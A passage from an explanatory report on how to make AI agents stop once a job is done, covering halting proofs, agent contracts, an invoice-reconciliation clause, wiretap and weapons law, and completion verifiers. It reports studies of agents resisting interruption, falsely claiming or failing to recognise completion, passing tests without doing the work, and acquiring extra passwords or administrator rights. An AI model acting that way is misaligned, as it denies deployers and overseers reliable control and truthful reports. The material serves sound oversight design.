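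Many actions usually fit the aspiration, so the agent can choose among them on other grounds. Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria, including "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or set out to cause disorder. An agent with administrator rights and extra passwords could cause more disorder than one with an ordinary account, so this criterion would favour the modest filing plan. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from default behaviour, such as what people normally do. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising either measure outright, since that would be another form of optimisation, and propose using the criteria to weight a random choice instead.

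A deployer can also write limits on particular outcomes into the aspiration. The tax agent's aspiration could require at least a 95% chance that all the forms arrive and at most a 1% chance that the agent ends up with administrator rights. That would rule out the second plan directly, but only because the deployer thought of administrator rights beforehand.

The guarantee covers only averages, and a total of 0 in half of all runs and 12 in the other half also averages 6, which is why Dima and colleagues discuss ways to reduce the variation. The proof also assumes a finite environment in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. Every run in such an environment eventually ends whatever the agent does, so the proof assumes halting and doesn't show how to bring it about. It further assumes that the agent has an accurate model of this environment, and no deployer has such a model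 of a company's computer systems.

### Guaranteed halting

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a halt into the agent itself. It starts from a result in the theory of computation that no program can examine every possible AI system and always decide correctly whether its outputs will meet a given standard. A program that could do this would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine for any program whether it will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can solve that problem.

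The result concerns arbitrary systems, so a designer can avoid it by building only systems that are certain to halt. A single pass through a neural network always finishes because it consists of a fixed number of calculations. An agent loop is not certain to finish, so Melo and colleagues add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The counter can be in the surrounding software or inside the model.

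They also describe a penalty for time. The agent's utility at time *t* in state *s* is

*U*(*t*, *s*) = *R*(*s*) − *c*(*t*)

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching the state and *c*(*t*) is a cost that always rises and eventually exceeds any possible reward. Suppose the reward is never more than 100 and the cost after *t* minutes is e^(0.1*t*). The cost passes 100 after about 46 minutes, and from then on no result is worth the time spent. For the enchanted broom, the rising cost would eventually outweigh the tiny gains from further checks, even if the broom could no longer see the water level. But a penalty affects only an agent that really chooses by this formula and can't tamper with the clock. A counter in the harness works on any agent that can't get round the harness.

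If an agent is guaranteed to halt, an inspector could in principle check its behaviour by trying every possible input and comparing each output with the standard. This is infeasible for all but the smallest systems, since an input of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters, has around 10³⁰ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to have a second program judge each output as it appears and replace any that fails with a harmless default. They assume that somebody has already written the standard, and acknowledge that writing it is the main practical difficulty.

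Melo and colleagues also state that halting doesn't make a system aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. An agent can do a lot of damage before it halts. A finite number of steps can also be very large. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a manageable bound, but a computer taking a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach it. In legal terms their counter is a limit, so it would guarantee that the tax agent's run ends but wouldn't show that any forms had arrived.

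### Agents built on language models

Bostrom, Soares and Armstrong all reason about agents that score their options and choose by the score. A language-model agent is not built around an explicit calculation of this kind, but training may still have given it tendencies that resemble maximising, so how readily it stops has to be tested by experiment.

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an open-ended task with no threshold. Each model could rewrite its own system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation. It could draft a version, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare that no further change was worthwhile. Stroganov ran each model nine times, normally for up to 20 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, Opus usually within three rounds. GPT-4o did so in one of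 its nine runs, and one run that Stroganov extended by hand reached 101 rounds.

The models are now old and nine runs each is a small sample, but the contrast is large, and it is evidence against the idea that all language-model agents are maximisers. GPT-4o's long run also looks different from the broom's, since GPT-4o kept elaborating its prompt and showed no sign of weighing whether another round was worth it. The result is much the same for a deployer, though, who may find that one model stops on its own while another needs the harness to stop it.

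Engineers can also apply thresholds to a language model's output. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that optimises a response for one main criterion while keeping the others at acceptable levels, without retraining the model. The main criterion still has no upper limit, and the paper leaves open whether the method reduces the harm from pursuing a flawed score too hard.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) warns that a sufficiently capable agent could resist or evade an interruption. If it does so because being stopped would lower its chance of success, as Soares argues, it should resist a halt on completion less than an interruption. If the harness halts the tax agent at 99% confidence, the agent's chance of success falls by at most one percentage point, whereas a halt after the tenth form would remove nearly all of it.

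The checking problem could still arise in a language-model agent told to make absolutely sure, although the cause would be the wording of the instruction and not a calculation of expected score. Armstrong's self-rewriting satisficer is a more remote concern, because a deployed agent usually can't retrain its own model. The maximising helper is closer to current practice, since many agents can start sub-agents and might tell one to "find every error you can".

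The completion test checks only the result, so it places no limit on the agent's means, however the agent chooses them. If an agent borrows two passwords and files all 100 forms, the receipts look the same whether it calculated that the passwords would help or copied a shortcut from its training text. To rule that plan out, the deployer has to restrict the agent's means separately, for example by giving it an account that can only file forms.

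## How to write a completion clause that can be enforced

A deployer would normally put the limits on how an agent may do its job in the same document as its completion test, budget and deadline. The document has to be clear enough for a regulator or court to decide afterwards whether the agent finished the job and whether it then stopped. Ye and Tan designed their proposed agent contracts to help engineers control costs, but the contracts also offer an outline for such a document.

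### The seven parts of an agent contract

Suppose a company wants an agent to reconcile 1,200 supplier invoices from October 2026. The agent has to match each invoice to a payment on the bank statement and enter it in a draft ledger. Ye and Tan write a contract as *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ), and the company could fill in the seven parts like this:

| Part | What it fixes | Invoice example |
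|---|---|---|
| *I*, input | What the agent receives | The 1,200 invoices, listed by number, and the October bank statement |
| *O*, output | The form and minimum quality of what it delivers | A draft ledger and a list of invoices it could not match |
| *S*, skills | The tools it may use | Reading the invoices and the statement, and writing to the draft ledger |
| *R*, resources | Its budget | €60 of computing and 10,000 tool calls |
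| *T*, time | The start and the longest permitted duration | 09:00 on Monday 2 November 2026, for at most 56 hours |
| Φ, success criteria | The conditions for having done the job | All invoices processed, books balanced, sample checked |
| Ψ, termination conditions | Events that end the contract regardless of success | Budget spent, time up, cancellation or fatal error |

Restrictions on how the agent does its work belong in the skills part. In Ye and Tan's example, an agent hired for data analysis may not use payment tools even if it can technically reach them.

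Φ is the completion test, and Ψ contains the limits and other stopping conditions. The record has to show which of the two ended the run, or a regulator couldn't tell whether the agent finished the job or ran out of budget.

Ye and Tan have every contract end in exactly one of four states. A contract is fulfilled if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits, violated if the agent breaks a resource or time constraint first, expired if time runs out, and terminated if someone cancels it from outside.

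These definitions overlap. An invoice agent still at work in the 57th hour has broken its time constraint and run out of time, so its contract is both violated and expired. Ye and Tan's formal conditions settle that case because only an overspent resource leads to "violated". But under the same conditions, a fatal error ends the contract without leading to any of the four states. And although an agent may make up to 10,000 tool calls, the contract becomes violated when the count reaches 10,000, so an agent that finishes the job on its last permitted call has both fulfilled and violated it.

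Engineers can tolerate such gaps, but lawyers would argue over them if a law penalized one state and not another. A legal version could add an error state and specify the order of the checks, for instance by checking for success before checking the limits.

### What the experiments measured

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The pair attempted each problem twice. One attempt was under a contract that allowed 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, with regular updates on how much they had used. The other had no contract, no token limit and up to six rounds.

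The contract cut average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The number of problems solved fell from 42 of 70 (60.0%) to 37 (52.9%). That difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of this size. The average run under contract used only 7% of its token budget, so the token limit can rarely have stopped a run. Most of the saving probably came from the lower cap on rounds and from the updates, which the experiment changed at the same time.

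In another experiment, a main agent divided a token budget among three workers, which researched 50 topics. The workers' shares together never exceeded the total, but one worker with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the harness halted it. As Ye and Tan explain, the harness can count the tokens a model call uses only after the call has finished, so it can refuse the next call but can't cut short one that uses too many. A clause should therefore forbid new calls once the budget is used up. If it forbade any overrun, an honest deployer could break it by accident.

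Tight limits can also make tasks harder to finish. On 50 logic puzzles, a model solved 70% with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning.

The experiment closest to a completion test covered 24 urgent crisis-communication tasks. Agents under contract had to reach a quality score of at least 0.80 within a capped number of rounds. They used 23% fewer tokens than agents without a contract, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted anything.

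All four experiments tested control over resources, not legal enforcement. Nobody disputed whether an agent had met a criterion, and no deployer stood to gain from writing a lenient one. The only sanction was halting the agent. Ye and Tan point out that punishing an agent makes little sense when it exists for a single task, so they attribute responsibility to the component that allocated the budget. A law would have to apply to the deployer behind that component.

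### A weighted score can hide a failed check

In Ye and Tan's scheme, each success condition φᵢ has a weight *w*ᵢ. The contract is fulfilled when the weights of the conditions that hold add up to at least a threshold θ:

Σ *w*ᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

The term 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the company's first draft sets θ = 0.8 and uses three conditions:

- The agent has processed all 1,200 invoices (weight 0.5).
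- The unexplained difference between the ledger and the bank statement is under €50 (weight 0.3).
- An accountant checks a sample of 60 invoices and finds at most one error (weight 0.2).

The agent processes every invoice and reduces the difference to €12, but the accountant finds nine errors in the sample. The score is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.8, so the run counts as finished.

| All processed | Difference under €50 | Sample passed | Score | Finished? |
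|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 | No |
| Two or more conditions fail | | | At most 0.5 | No |

The accountant's verdict never affects the outcome. If the agent has processed all the invoices and balanced the books, the run passes whatever the accountant finds. If it hasn't done both, the run fails even if the accountant finds no errors in the sample. The company could still truthfully tell a regulator that a human checks the agent's work and that the check counts towards the result.

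A condition is essential only if the others can't reach θ on their own. When the weights add up to 1, its weight *w* must satisfy 1 − *w* < θ, or *w* > 1 − θ. With θ at 0.8, an essential condition needs a weight above 0.2, so the accountant's check, at exactly 0.2, isn't essential. Raising θ to 0.85 would make all three conditions essential, but few readers of the clause would notice the difference.

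It is simpler to require every essential condition by name:

*C*(*s*) = 1 only if φ₁ and φ₂ and φ₃ all hold.

Ye and Tan's framework allows this, and one of their examples joins "response generated" and "reviewed" with AND in a single condition. The company can still score things it would like but doesn't need, such as tidy ledger descriptions, as long as those scores don't affect whether the job counts as done.

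### The invoice clause in full

The three conditions still need better wording, even if the agent must meet all of them. An agent could "process" 300 difficult invoices by filing them under "miscellaneous". It could write its own explanation for a difference so that it no longer counts as "unexplained". Two mistakes could also cancel out, leaving the total correct when one invoice is entered €4,000 too high and another €4,000 too low. The draft doesn't define "error" either, so people could disagree about whether a misspelt supplier name is one.

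A tighter version might read:

1. The job covers the 1,200 invoices on the attached list and no others.
2. The job is finished when all of these conditions hold:
   - (a) The agent has matched every listed invoice to a bank payment, except for at most 12 that it has put on a list of exceptions with reasons.
   - (b) The differences between the matched invoices and their payments total less than €50, counting overpayments and underpayments alike as positive amounts.
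   - (c) An accountant who did not set up the agent has drawn 60 matched invoices at random, after the agent submitted the ledger. At most one of them has a wrong amount, supplier, date or tax code.
3. The agent stops work when it submits the ledger. If the ledger fails condition (a), (b) or (c), the agent may resume once, and the accountant then draws a new sample.
4. The run ends at 17:00 Paris time on Wednesday 4 November 2026, or earlier if the agent has spent €60 on computing or made 10,000 tool calls. The harness starts no model or tool call after that point.
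5. The finance director wrote this clause on 30 October 2026. Only the finance director may change it, and must record the old wording, the new wording, the time and the reason.
6. If the run ends before the job is finished, the ledger stays out of the company's accounts and the invoices go to the accounts staff.

Another person can later check each condition against the ledger, the bank statement or the accountant's worksheet. It is easy to write a condition that can't be checked in practice. Ye and Tan's example of a minimum quality level is a code-review agent that must correctly identify 80% of the issues. A company reviewing new code can't calculate that percentage because it doesn't know how many faults the code contains, though a researcher who had planted ten faults in a program could.

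The clause also sets tolerances of €50, 12 exceptions and one faulty invoice in the sample. Without any tolerance, a single illegible invoice could stop the agent from ever finishing. A vague tolerance, such as "substantially correct", would leave people to argue after the run about what it means. How much a sample of 60 reveals about the other invoices is a statistical question, and the agent may still be unable to meet a tolerance that looks reasonable.

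Ye and Tan treat a deadline as a start time plus a duration, which works only if the contract fixes the start. The invoice clause gives a date, an hour and a time zone, so the deadline doesn't move if someone restarts the agent.

Someone other than the agent has to write the test, because an agent could choose one that its work already passed. This complicates multi-agent systems such as Ye and Tan's framework, in which a main agent drafts contracts for its workers, including their success criteria. The main agent could still do this to organise the work, provided that only the deployer's test can establish that the whole run is complete.

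The deployer may have good reasons to change a test during the run, for instance if 40 of the invoices turn out to be duplicates. But a manager who sees a difference of €70 might also raise the tolerance to €75. Both changes would look the same in the final version of the clause. A record of the old wording and the time of the change lets a regulator see whether the deployer changed the test after it knew the result.

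The last paragraph of the clause covers failure. Without it, a half-finished ledger would still exist on Wednesday evening, and someone might use it as if it were complete.

### Precise rules and general standards

The invoice clause is long, and the company would need a different one for its next job. Legislators might prefer a single sentence that forbids anyone to run an agent for longer than its purpose requires. Lawyers call an open-ended requirement like this a standard, and they call a precise one, such as a deadline, a rule. Whoever writes a rule makes most of the decisions in advance, whereas a standard leaves them to a judge or regulator who reviews the case later.

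Suppose the invoice agent has matched everything after 20 hours and spends another 25 rechecking its work. Under the standard, the company could argue that careful bookkeeping requires rechecking, and a court might need to hear from accountants about how much is normal. The company couldn't be sure in advance how much rechecking the court would accept. An engineer also couldn't program a harness to stop an agent when its work is "no longer necessary" without first turning that phrase into a test.

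However, the standard has an advantage over a badly chosen rule. If the matching normally takes two hours, a 56-hour limit lets the company run the agent far longer than necessary. A deployer that writes its own clauses can always choose generous limits, and a regulator that checks only for compliance with the clause would find nothing wrong. A legislator can use both a precise clause to stop the agent and a general standard to judge the clause.

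### Wiretap orders

American wiretap law has for decades combined an objective with a time limit. The Wiretap Act of 1968 generally requires investigators to get a judge's order before they intercept private communications. Under section 2518 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, a judge may not authorise interception for "longer than is necessary to achieve the objective of the authorization", or for more than thirty days. Every order must also say that interception ends when investigators achieve the objective, or after thirty days if they haven't.

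Judges write both endings into their orders. *United States v. Kirkland* (1989), a decision of the federal court for the Middle District of Georgia, reproduces an order that repeats them almost word for word.

The Act also requires anyone who wants to continue after a first success to justify it in advance. An applicant must describe the type of communication sought and state how long the interception needs to last. If the interception shouldn't end automatically when investigators first obtain such a communication, the application must give facts showing that more of the same type are probable. The order must then state whether the interception ends automatically at that point. A law on agents could likewise end a run by default at the first passed test, and require a deployer who wants to continue past it to explain why before the run begins.

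Other provisions resemble the duties to check and record. The judge may demand reports on progress towards the objective and on the need to continue. Where possible, investigators must record what they intercept in a way that prevents editing. They must hand the recordings to the judge for sealing as soon as the order expires, and the courts keep them for at least ten years. Under the Act, the order's time limit starts on the first day of interception or ten days after the order, whichever is earlier, so investigators can't hold an unused order for months.

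Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Gangi* (1999) reports that Judge Denny Chin enforced the thirty-day rule to the day, excluding wiretap evidence from the 31st day. He held that "thirty days" means calendar days, not thirty 24-hour periods, which can touch 31 dates. Even a rule this plain needed a court to interpret it, which is a reason to put an hour and a time zone in the invoice clause.

Official figures suggest that the deadline affects how long wiretaps last more than the objective does. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps and 1,242 extensions in 2025. Both original orders and extensions lasted 30 days on average. Since 30 days is the legal maximum, nearly all applicants must have asked for, and received, about as long as the law allows.

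Together, the orders and extensions come to about 51 authorised days per wiretap:

(1,735 + 1,242) × 30 / 1,735 ≈ 51

Installed wiretaps ran for 47 days on average, about nine-tenths of the average authorized period. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of wiretaps and prosecutors had not yet supplied data on 329 of them. But if investigators had often stopped early because they had reached their objective, the gap would probably be wider.

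These figures don't show why each wiretap ended. Many investigations may need more than a month. But an objective can also be so broad that investigators seldom meet it, since a drug network usually has another supplier to identify. The longest federal wiretap that ended in 2025 was in a drug case in the Central District of California. It was extended ten times and lasted 330 days, exactly eleven thirty-day periods.

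To extend an order, investigators have to apply again, report the results so far or reasonably explain why there are none, and persuade the judge to make the same findings as before. Under Department of Justice guidance, prosecutors should include quotations from the intercepted communications, at least one from within seven days of the department's approval, or explain why they have none and still need to continue. Even so, a judge extended one authorisation for six further thirty-day periods, according to the opinion in *United States v. Gangi*. A renewable deadline therefore needs its own controls.

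Defendants also have a strong reason to enforce the thirty-day rule, because they want to keep wiretap evidence out of their trials. They receive the order and the application at least ten days beforehand, and they can ask the court to suppress anything investigators intercepted outside the order's terms. The Act provides this remedy for phone calls and spoken conversations but not for electronic messages.

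An invoice agent that works a day past its deadline has no such opponent. The suppliers don't know about the clause, and the company has no reason to complain about itself. A law on agents would need to give the record to someone who has a reason to read it and can ask for a remedy, such as an auditor, a regulator or a customer the agent has harmed.

### Time and area limits for autonomous weapons

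The US military has a requirement of this kind for some of its machines. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, covers weapons with autonomous functions. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes the definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

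The directive took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the department, now called the Department of War, to update it within 90 days. The department's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 version on 13 August 2026, about three weeks before the deadline.

In that version, testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the previous version limited only time. The 2023 revision added the area and replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

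Instead of requiring the agent to stop at 17:00 on Wednesday, the invoice clause could let it ask the finance director for another two hours, as long as it did nothing while it waited for an answer. The director's permission would also leave a record of who decided to continue.

The directive is less useful as a model for the limit itself, since this provision sets no number of hours or square kilometres and leaves both to the intentions of the commander and operator. This makes sense for a rule that covers both a missile and a system that defends a base for months, but an unwritten intention is hard to check afterwards. The directive also does not require a weapon's whole deployment to end. For a system with a standing job, such as defending a base, the time limit applies to each engagement.

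The directive doesn't cover ordinary AI agents because it excludes systems that are not weapons. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that operates in cyberspace, so it wouldn't cover even a military agent that broke into computer networks.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the limits work. Nine months after the directive took effect, DefenseScoop found the department unwilling to discuss its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2023 version also requires fewer reviews. Breaking Defense reports that weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles don't need senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire at equipment, not people. These weapons must still meet the requirement on time and area.

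People also disagree about the definitions that determine which weapons need a review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse it with related terms. A law on AI agents would have the same problem with "agent".

Another weakness is that the directive is internal policy, so the executive branch can rewrite all of it without a vote, whereas only Congress can lengthen the thirty-day limit in the Wiretap Act. An update is already planned. On 12 June 2026 Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision, including shorter testing and less room for human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes the letter's list of the protections the directive now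 provides, which include limits on area and the ability to terminate.

### Mine closure in Western Australia

Mining law has the closest counterpart to a completion test, and uses the term "completion criteria". Western Australia requires mining companies to prepare closure plans that describe the condition in which they will leave the land. The regulator expects a closed mine to be safe, stable, free of pollution, and able to support an agreed use such as grazing or native vegetation. A company's completion criteria state these aims in measurable terms, such as the number of native plants per hectare.

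Final sign-off for a large mine is uncommon, partly because some of the criteria concern the future. A surveyor can measure a slope on the day the company finishes shaping it, but it may be a long time before anyone can tell whether the slope will survive heavy rain or whether the plants will reproduce.

An agent's deployer can face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the invoice clause also required that no supplier dispute an entry within 90 days, the agent couldn't pass its test until February. The company should separate the end of the run from its final acceptance of the work. The agent would stop in November, a person would check for disputes in February, and any corrections would be a new job with its own completion clause.

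## Checking that the job is done and the agent has stopped

A completion clause takes effect only when a verifier applies it, and the verifier can make two kinds of error. In a false completion, it accepts an unfinished job, for instance if the harness closes the invoice run with 300 invoices unmatched. In a false continuation, it fails to recognise that the job is done, so the agent keeps rechecking a ledger that already meets every condition.

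A verifier can avoid all false completions by accepting nothing, or all false continuations by accepting everything. The proposed rule is mainly aimed at agents that keep working after the job is done, so a deployer who fears a penalty could choose a lenient verifier and leave customers with unfinished work. A regulator would therefore need to know both error rates.

| Verifier | What it would do for the invoices | Main weakness |
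|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Announce that the ledger is finished | It judges its own work |
| A second model | Read the record of the run and judge whether the ledger is complete | It can err in both directions |
| A deterministic program, which always gives the same answer for the same input | Recalculate the differences and count the exceptions | It checks only what someone has written into it |
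| A person | Compare 60 invoices with the originals | People are slow and inconsistent, and often see only a sample |
| An outside auditor | Review the clause, the ledger and the accountant's work | The review usually comes after the run |

### The agent's own report

Under the proposed rule, an agent couldn't verify its own work, but most common agent frameworks allow it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined how 17 widely used frameworks end a run. In ordinary use, 13 rely on a signal from the model, such as a set phrase, a call to a special "finish" tool or a message without a tool call. In three others, the framework's own code determines when to stop. The documentation for the remaining one, CrewAI, gave a step cap but no rule for normal completion. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover the main products, so 13 in 17 isn't an estimate of the share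 across all agent software.

They then tested whether models could accurately report their progress on a task. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer with a telecom or retail problem. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag saying whether it was gathering information, ready to act, partway through or finished. A program determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and checking its state before reading the model's tag. Before the agent's first action, the state couldn't show whether it was still gathering information or ready to act, so either tag counted as correct.

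Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually left the tag out. Among the others, accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task:

| Model | Before acting | Partway through | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped its replies in a data format that broke the tag rule, so its figures are based on the tags inside the wrapping. Claude Opus 5, which ran only part of the set, was right 94.7% of the time partway through and 63.6% at the end.

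GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 lost track of the current stage during the work, and most of their wrong tags named a stage they had already passed. The three newer models tracked the stage well during the work, but their tags were correct only 48–64% of the time once the work was finished. All their wrong tags at that point named an earlier stage, the error that would lead to false continuation.

Part of this error may come from a disagreement about what "finished" means. The benchmark counts most telecom tasks as finished when the phone's settings are right. All of GPT-6 Astra's correct "finished" tags came after a customer message that suggested the problem was solved. The model never reported completion in the 42 cases where the fix was in place but the customer hadn't yet confirmed it. A careful support worker might also wait for the customer, and a written completion test would specify whether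 the agent should.

The tags in this experiment didn't control the runs. In another version of the benchmark, which has no customer, the model ends the run by calling a function named "done". In that version, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30 of 114 tasks and GPT-4.1 on 63. In one run, the model called "done" with the connection at 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200. But a zero doesn't always mean that the model wrongly claimed success.

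Wang and colleagues also wrote scripted tasks in which they could change one condition at a time. In one test, they removed a tool the model still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of replies that wrongly claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, although no more of the task had been done. An agent that passes its last step to a sub-agent might make the same mistake, so a verifier should check for the result of that step.

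*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that outside content can keep an agent from recognising that it has finished, and that agents are less vulnerable to this on tasks with objectively verifiable results.

This exposes a weakness in the invoice clause, under which the accountant draws a sample only after the agent submits the ledger. An agent that doesn't recognise it has finished won't submit the ledger and will keep working until it reaches a limit. The harness should therefore run the quick parts of the test regularly, say once an hour, without waiting for the agent to submit.

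### Replacing the report with evidence

A deterministic program can check whether the evidence supports an agent's answer. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) calls this principle evidence-carrying termination and builds a verifier on it. The agent may finish only by submitting a certificate that links each part of its answer to tool results in the record of the run. If the invoice agent reported total differences of €12, for example, it would have to cite the invoices and bank payments behind that figure and name the calculation.

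The program then checks the certificate in order:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this record. The program compares digests, which are short codes calculated from the data that change if the data change.
2. Every required part of the answer is present, with no forbidden extras or conflicting entries.
3. Each cited tool result exists, and the tool call behind it succeeded.
4. The evidence concerns the right company, period and level of detail.
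5. The calculation is one that the task allows, such as a sum or a difference.
6. When the program repeats the calculation, it gets the reported figure, within a stated tolerance.

If any check fails, or the program itself has an error, the run continues and the agent receives the reason.

Liu compared this with two other ways of ending a run. One copied an existing controller, whose shortcuts let many answers through without a real check. The other used a second model that read the full record. The main comparison used 22 invented data tasks, each run three times from an unfinished point and three times from a point where all the evidence was already there.

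| Way of ending the run | Premature stops, out of 66 unfinished starts | False continuations, out of 66 finished starts | Answers completed with support, out of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Second model | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Certificate check | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The certificate check was no slower than the controller to recognise finished work, and it never stopped a run early. The second model made many errors of both kinds, recognising finished work late and stopping runs early. On average, a run with the certificate check took 0.9 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than one with the controller, and cost a quarter of a US cent more. That extra cost would be negligible for the invoice agent, which has a budget of €60, though a certificate covering 1,200 invoices would cost more than one for Liu's small tasks.

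These results favour the certificate somewhat, because Liu designed most of the faults around what it checks. On three kinds of fault that he held back for the final study, the certificate still never stopped early in 18 runs, while the controller did so in 6 of 18. All the runs used one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The true error rate could also be above zero, even though there were no errors in 66 runs. Even if the runs were independent, a verifier that stopped early 4% of the time would have about a 7% chance of making no errors in 66 runs.

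The more important limit is that the program certifies the record without checking that it is accurate. If the bank connection supplied September's payments under October's dates, the invoice agent could produce a valid certificate even though its ledger was wrong. Liu acknowledges that dishonest software could invent a consistent set of tool results. The check also depends on the requirements covering everything important.

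### Passing the test without doing the job

Programmers often leave things out of tests, and the best evidence of how much this matters comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. It uses automated tests to check whether an agent's code change solves each problem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written them.

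The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed. Some failed to solve the problem, others broke code elsewhere, and many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR adjusted its estimate of one half for the maintainers' inconsistency, because they accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR doesn't present the result as a limit on what they can do. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, but newer benchmarks also show a gap when maintainers set the standard. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives a change zero if it fails any requirement that maintainers consider essential, and otherwise a weighted score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition sells a coding agent and chose difficult tasks, so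 the figure can't be compared directly with METR's. In one typical failure, the agent fixes a fault in the place the user mentions but leaves the same fault in neighbouring code.

A deployer can find some of the flaws in a completion test by trying it on work whose quality is known. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 100 programming tasks. Each grading program had to give full marks to a correct solution and zero to the untouched code and to a change with no effect. For nearly half the tasks, it also had to classify lazy solutions and solutions designed to fool it. The company could test its invoice check in the same way on a correct ledger, an empty one, and one that files every difficult invoice under "miscellaneous".

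A test can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may reject other valid solutions. An agent would then keep working on a finished job. Rejecting a valid solution seems less common in METR's sample than accepting an invalid one. Maintainers reviewed changes that the tests had rejected for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

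### People and samples

Having a person approve the work doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up software. Of 30 changes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had worked.

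The accountant in the invoice clause does measure something, but a sample of 60 proves less than it seems to. Suppose 5% of the ledger's entries are wrong. If each invoice in the sample has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of finding at most one error is

0.95⁶⁰ + 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.046 + 0.145 ≈ 0.19

So a ledger with about 60 wrong invoices would pass 19% of the time. Other error rates give these results:

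| True error rate | Wrong invoices in 1,200 | Chance that the sample passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 88% |
| 2% | 24 | 66% |
| 5% | 60 | 19% |
| 8% | 96 | 4% |
| 10% | 120 | 1% |

Checking a sample reliably catches a very bad ledger, but it doesn't distinguish well between error rates of 1% and 2%. It also rejects a ledger with an error rate of only 1% about one time in eight, so the agent has to go back and revise a ledger that the company might have accepted.

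The calculation assumes that the accountant notices every error. If the accountant misses one in five, a ledger with a true error rate of 5% looks like one with 4%, and its chance of passing rises from 19% to 30%. The clause also allows a second submission with a new sample. Even if the accountant notices every error, an agent that resubmitted the same ledger would have about a 35% chance of passing on one of the two attempts.

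The company should therefore decide what error rate it can accept before choosing the sample. If it checked 93 invoices and again allowed one error, a ledger with errors in 5% of its invoices would have just below a 5% chance of passing. If the first sample fails, the second could be larger to make up for the extra chance of passing that a second try gives.

The accountant's incentives matter too. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, so they earned nothing extra for accepting a change. The company's own accountant may want the October books closed. An outside auditor has less reason to hurry, but may want to keep the client if the deployer chooses and pays them.

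Having an auditor decide when each run ends would also be too slow and expensive. The harness could instead run the deterministic checks throughout the run and call the accountant once they pass. The auditor could then examine a few completed runs each year.

### What a halt has to reach

When the verifier accepts the result, ending the main agent's loop may still leave a good deal of the run active, as in the earlier example of the meeting room:

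| What may still be active | Example | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | A second agent is still comparing hotels | List every agent as it starts and end each one |
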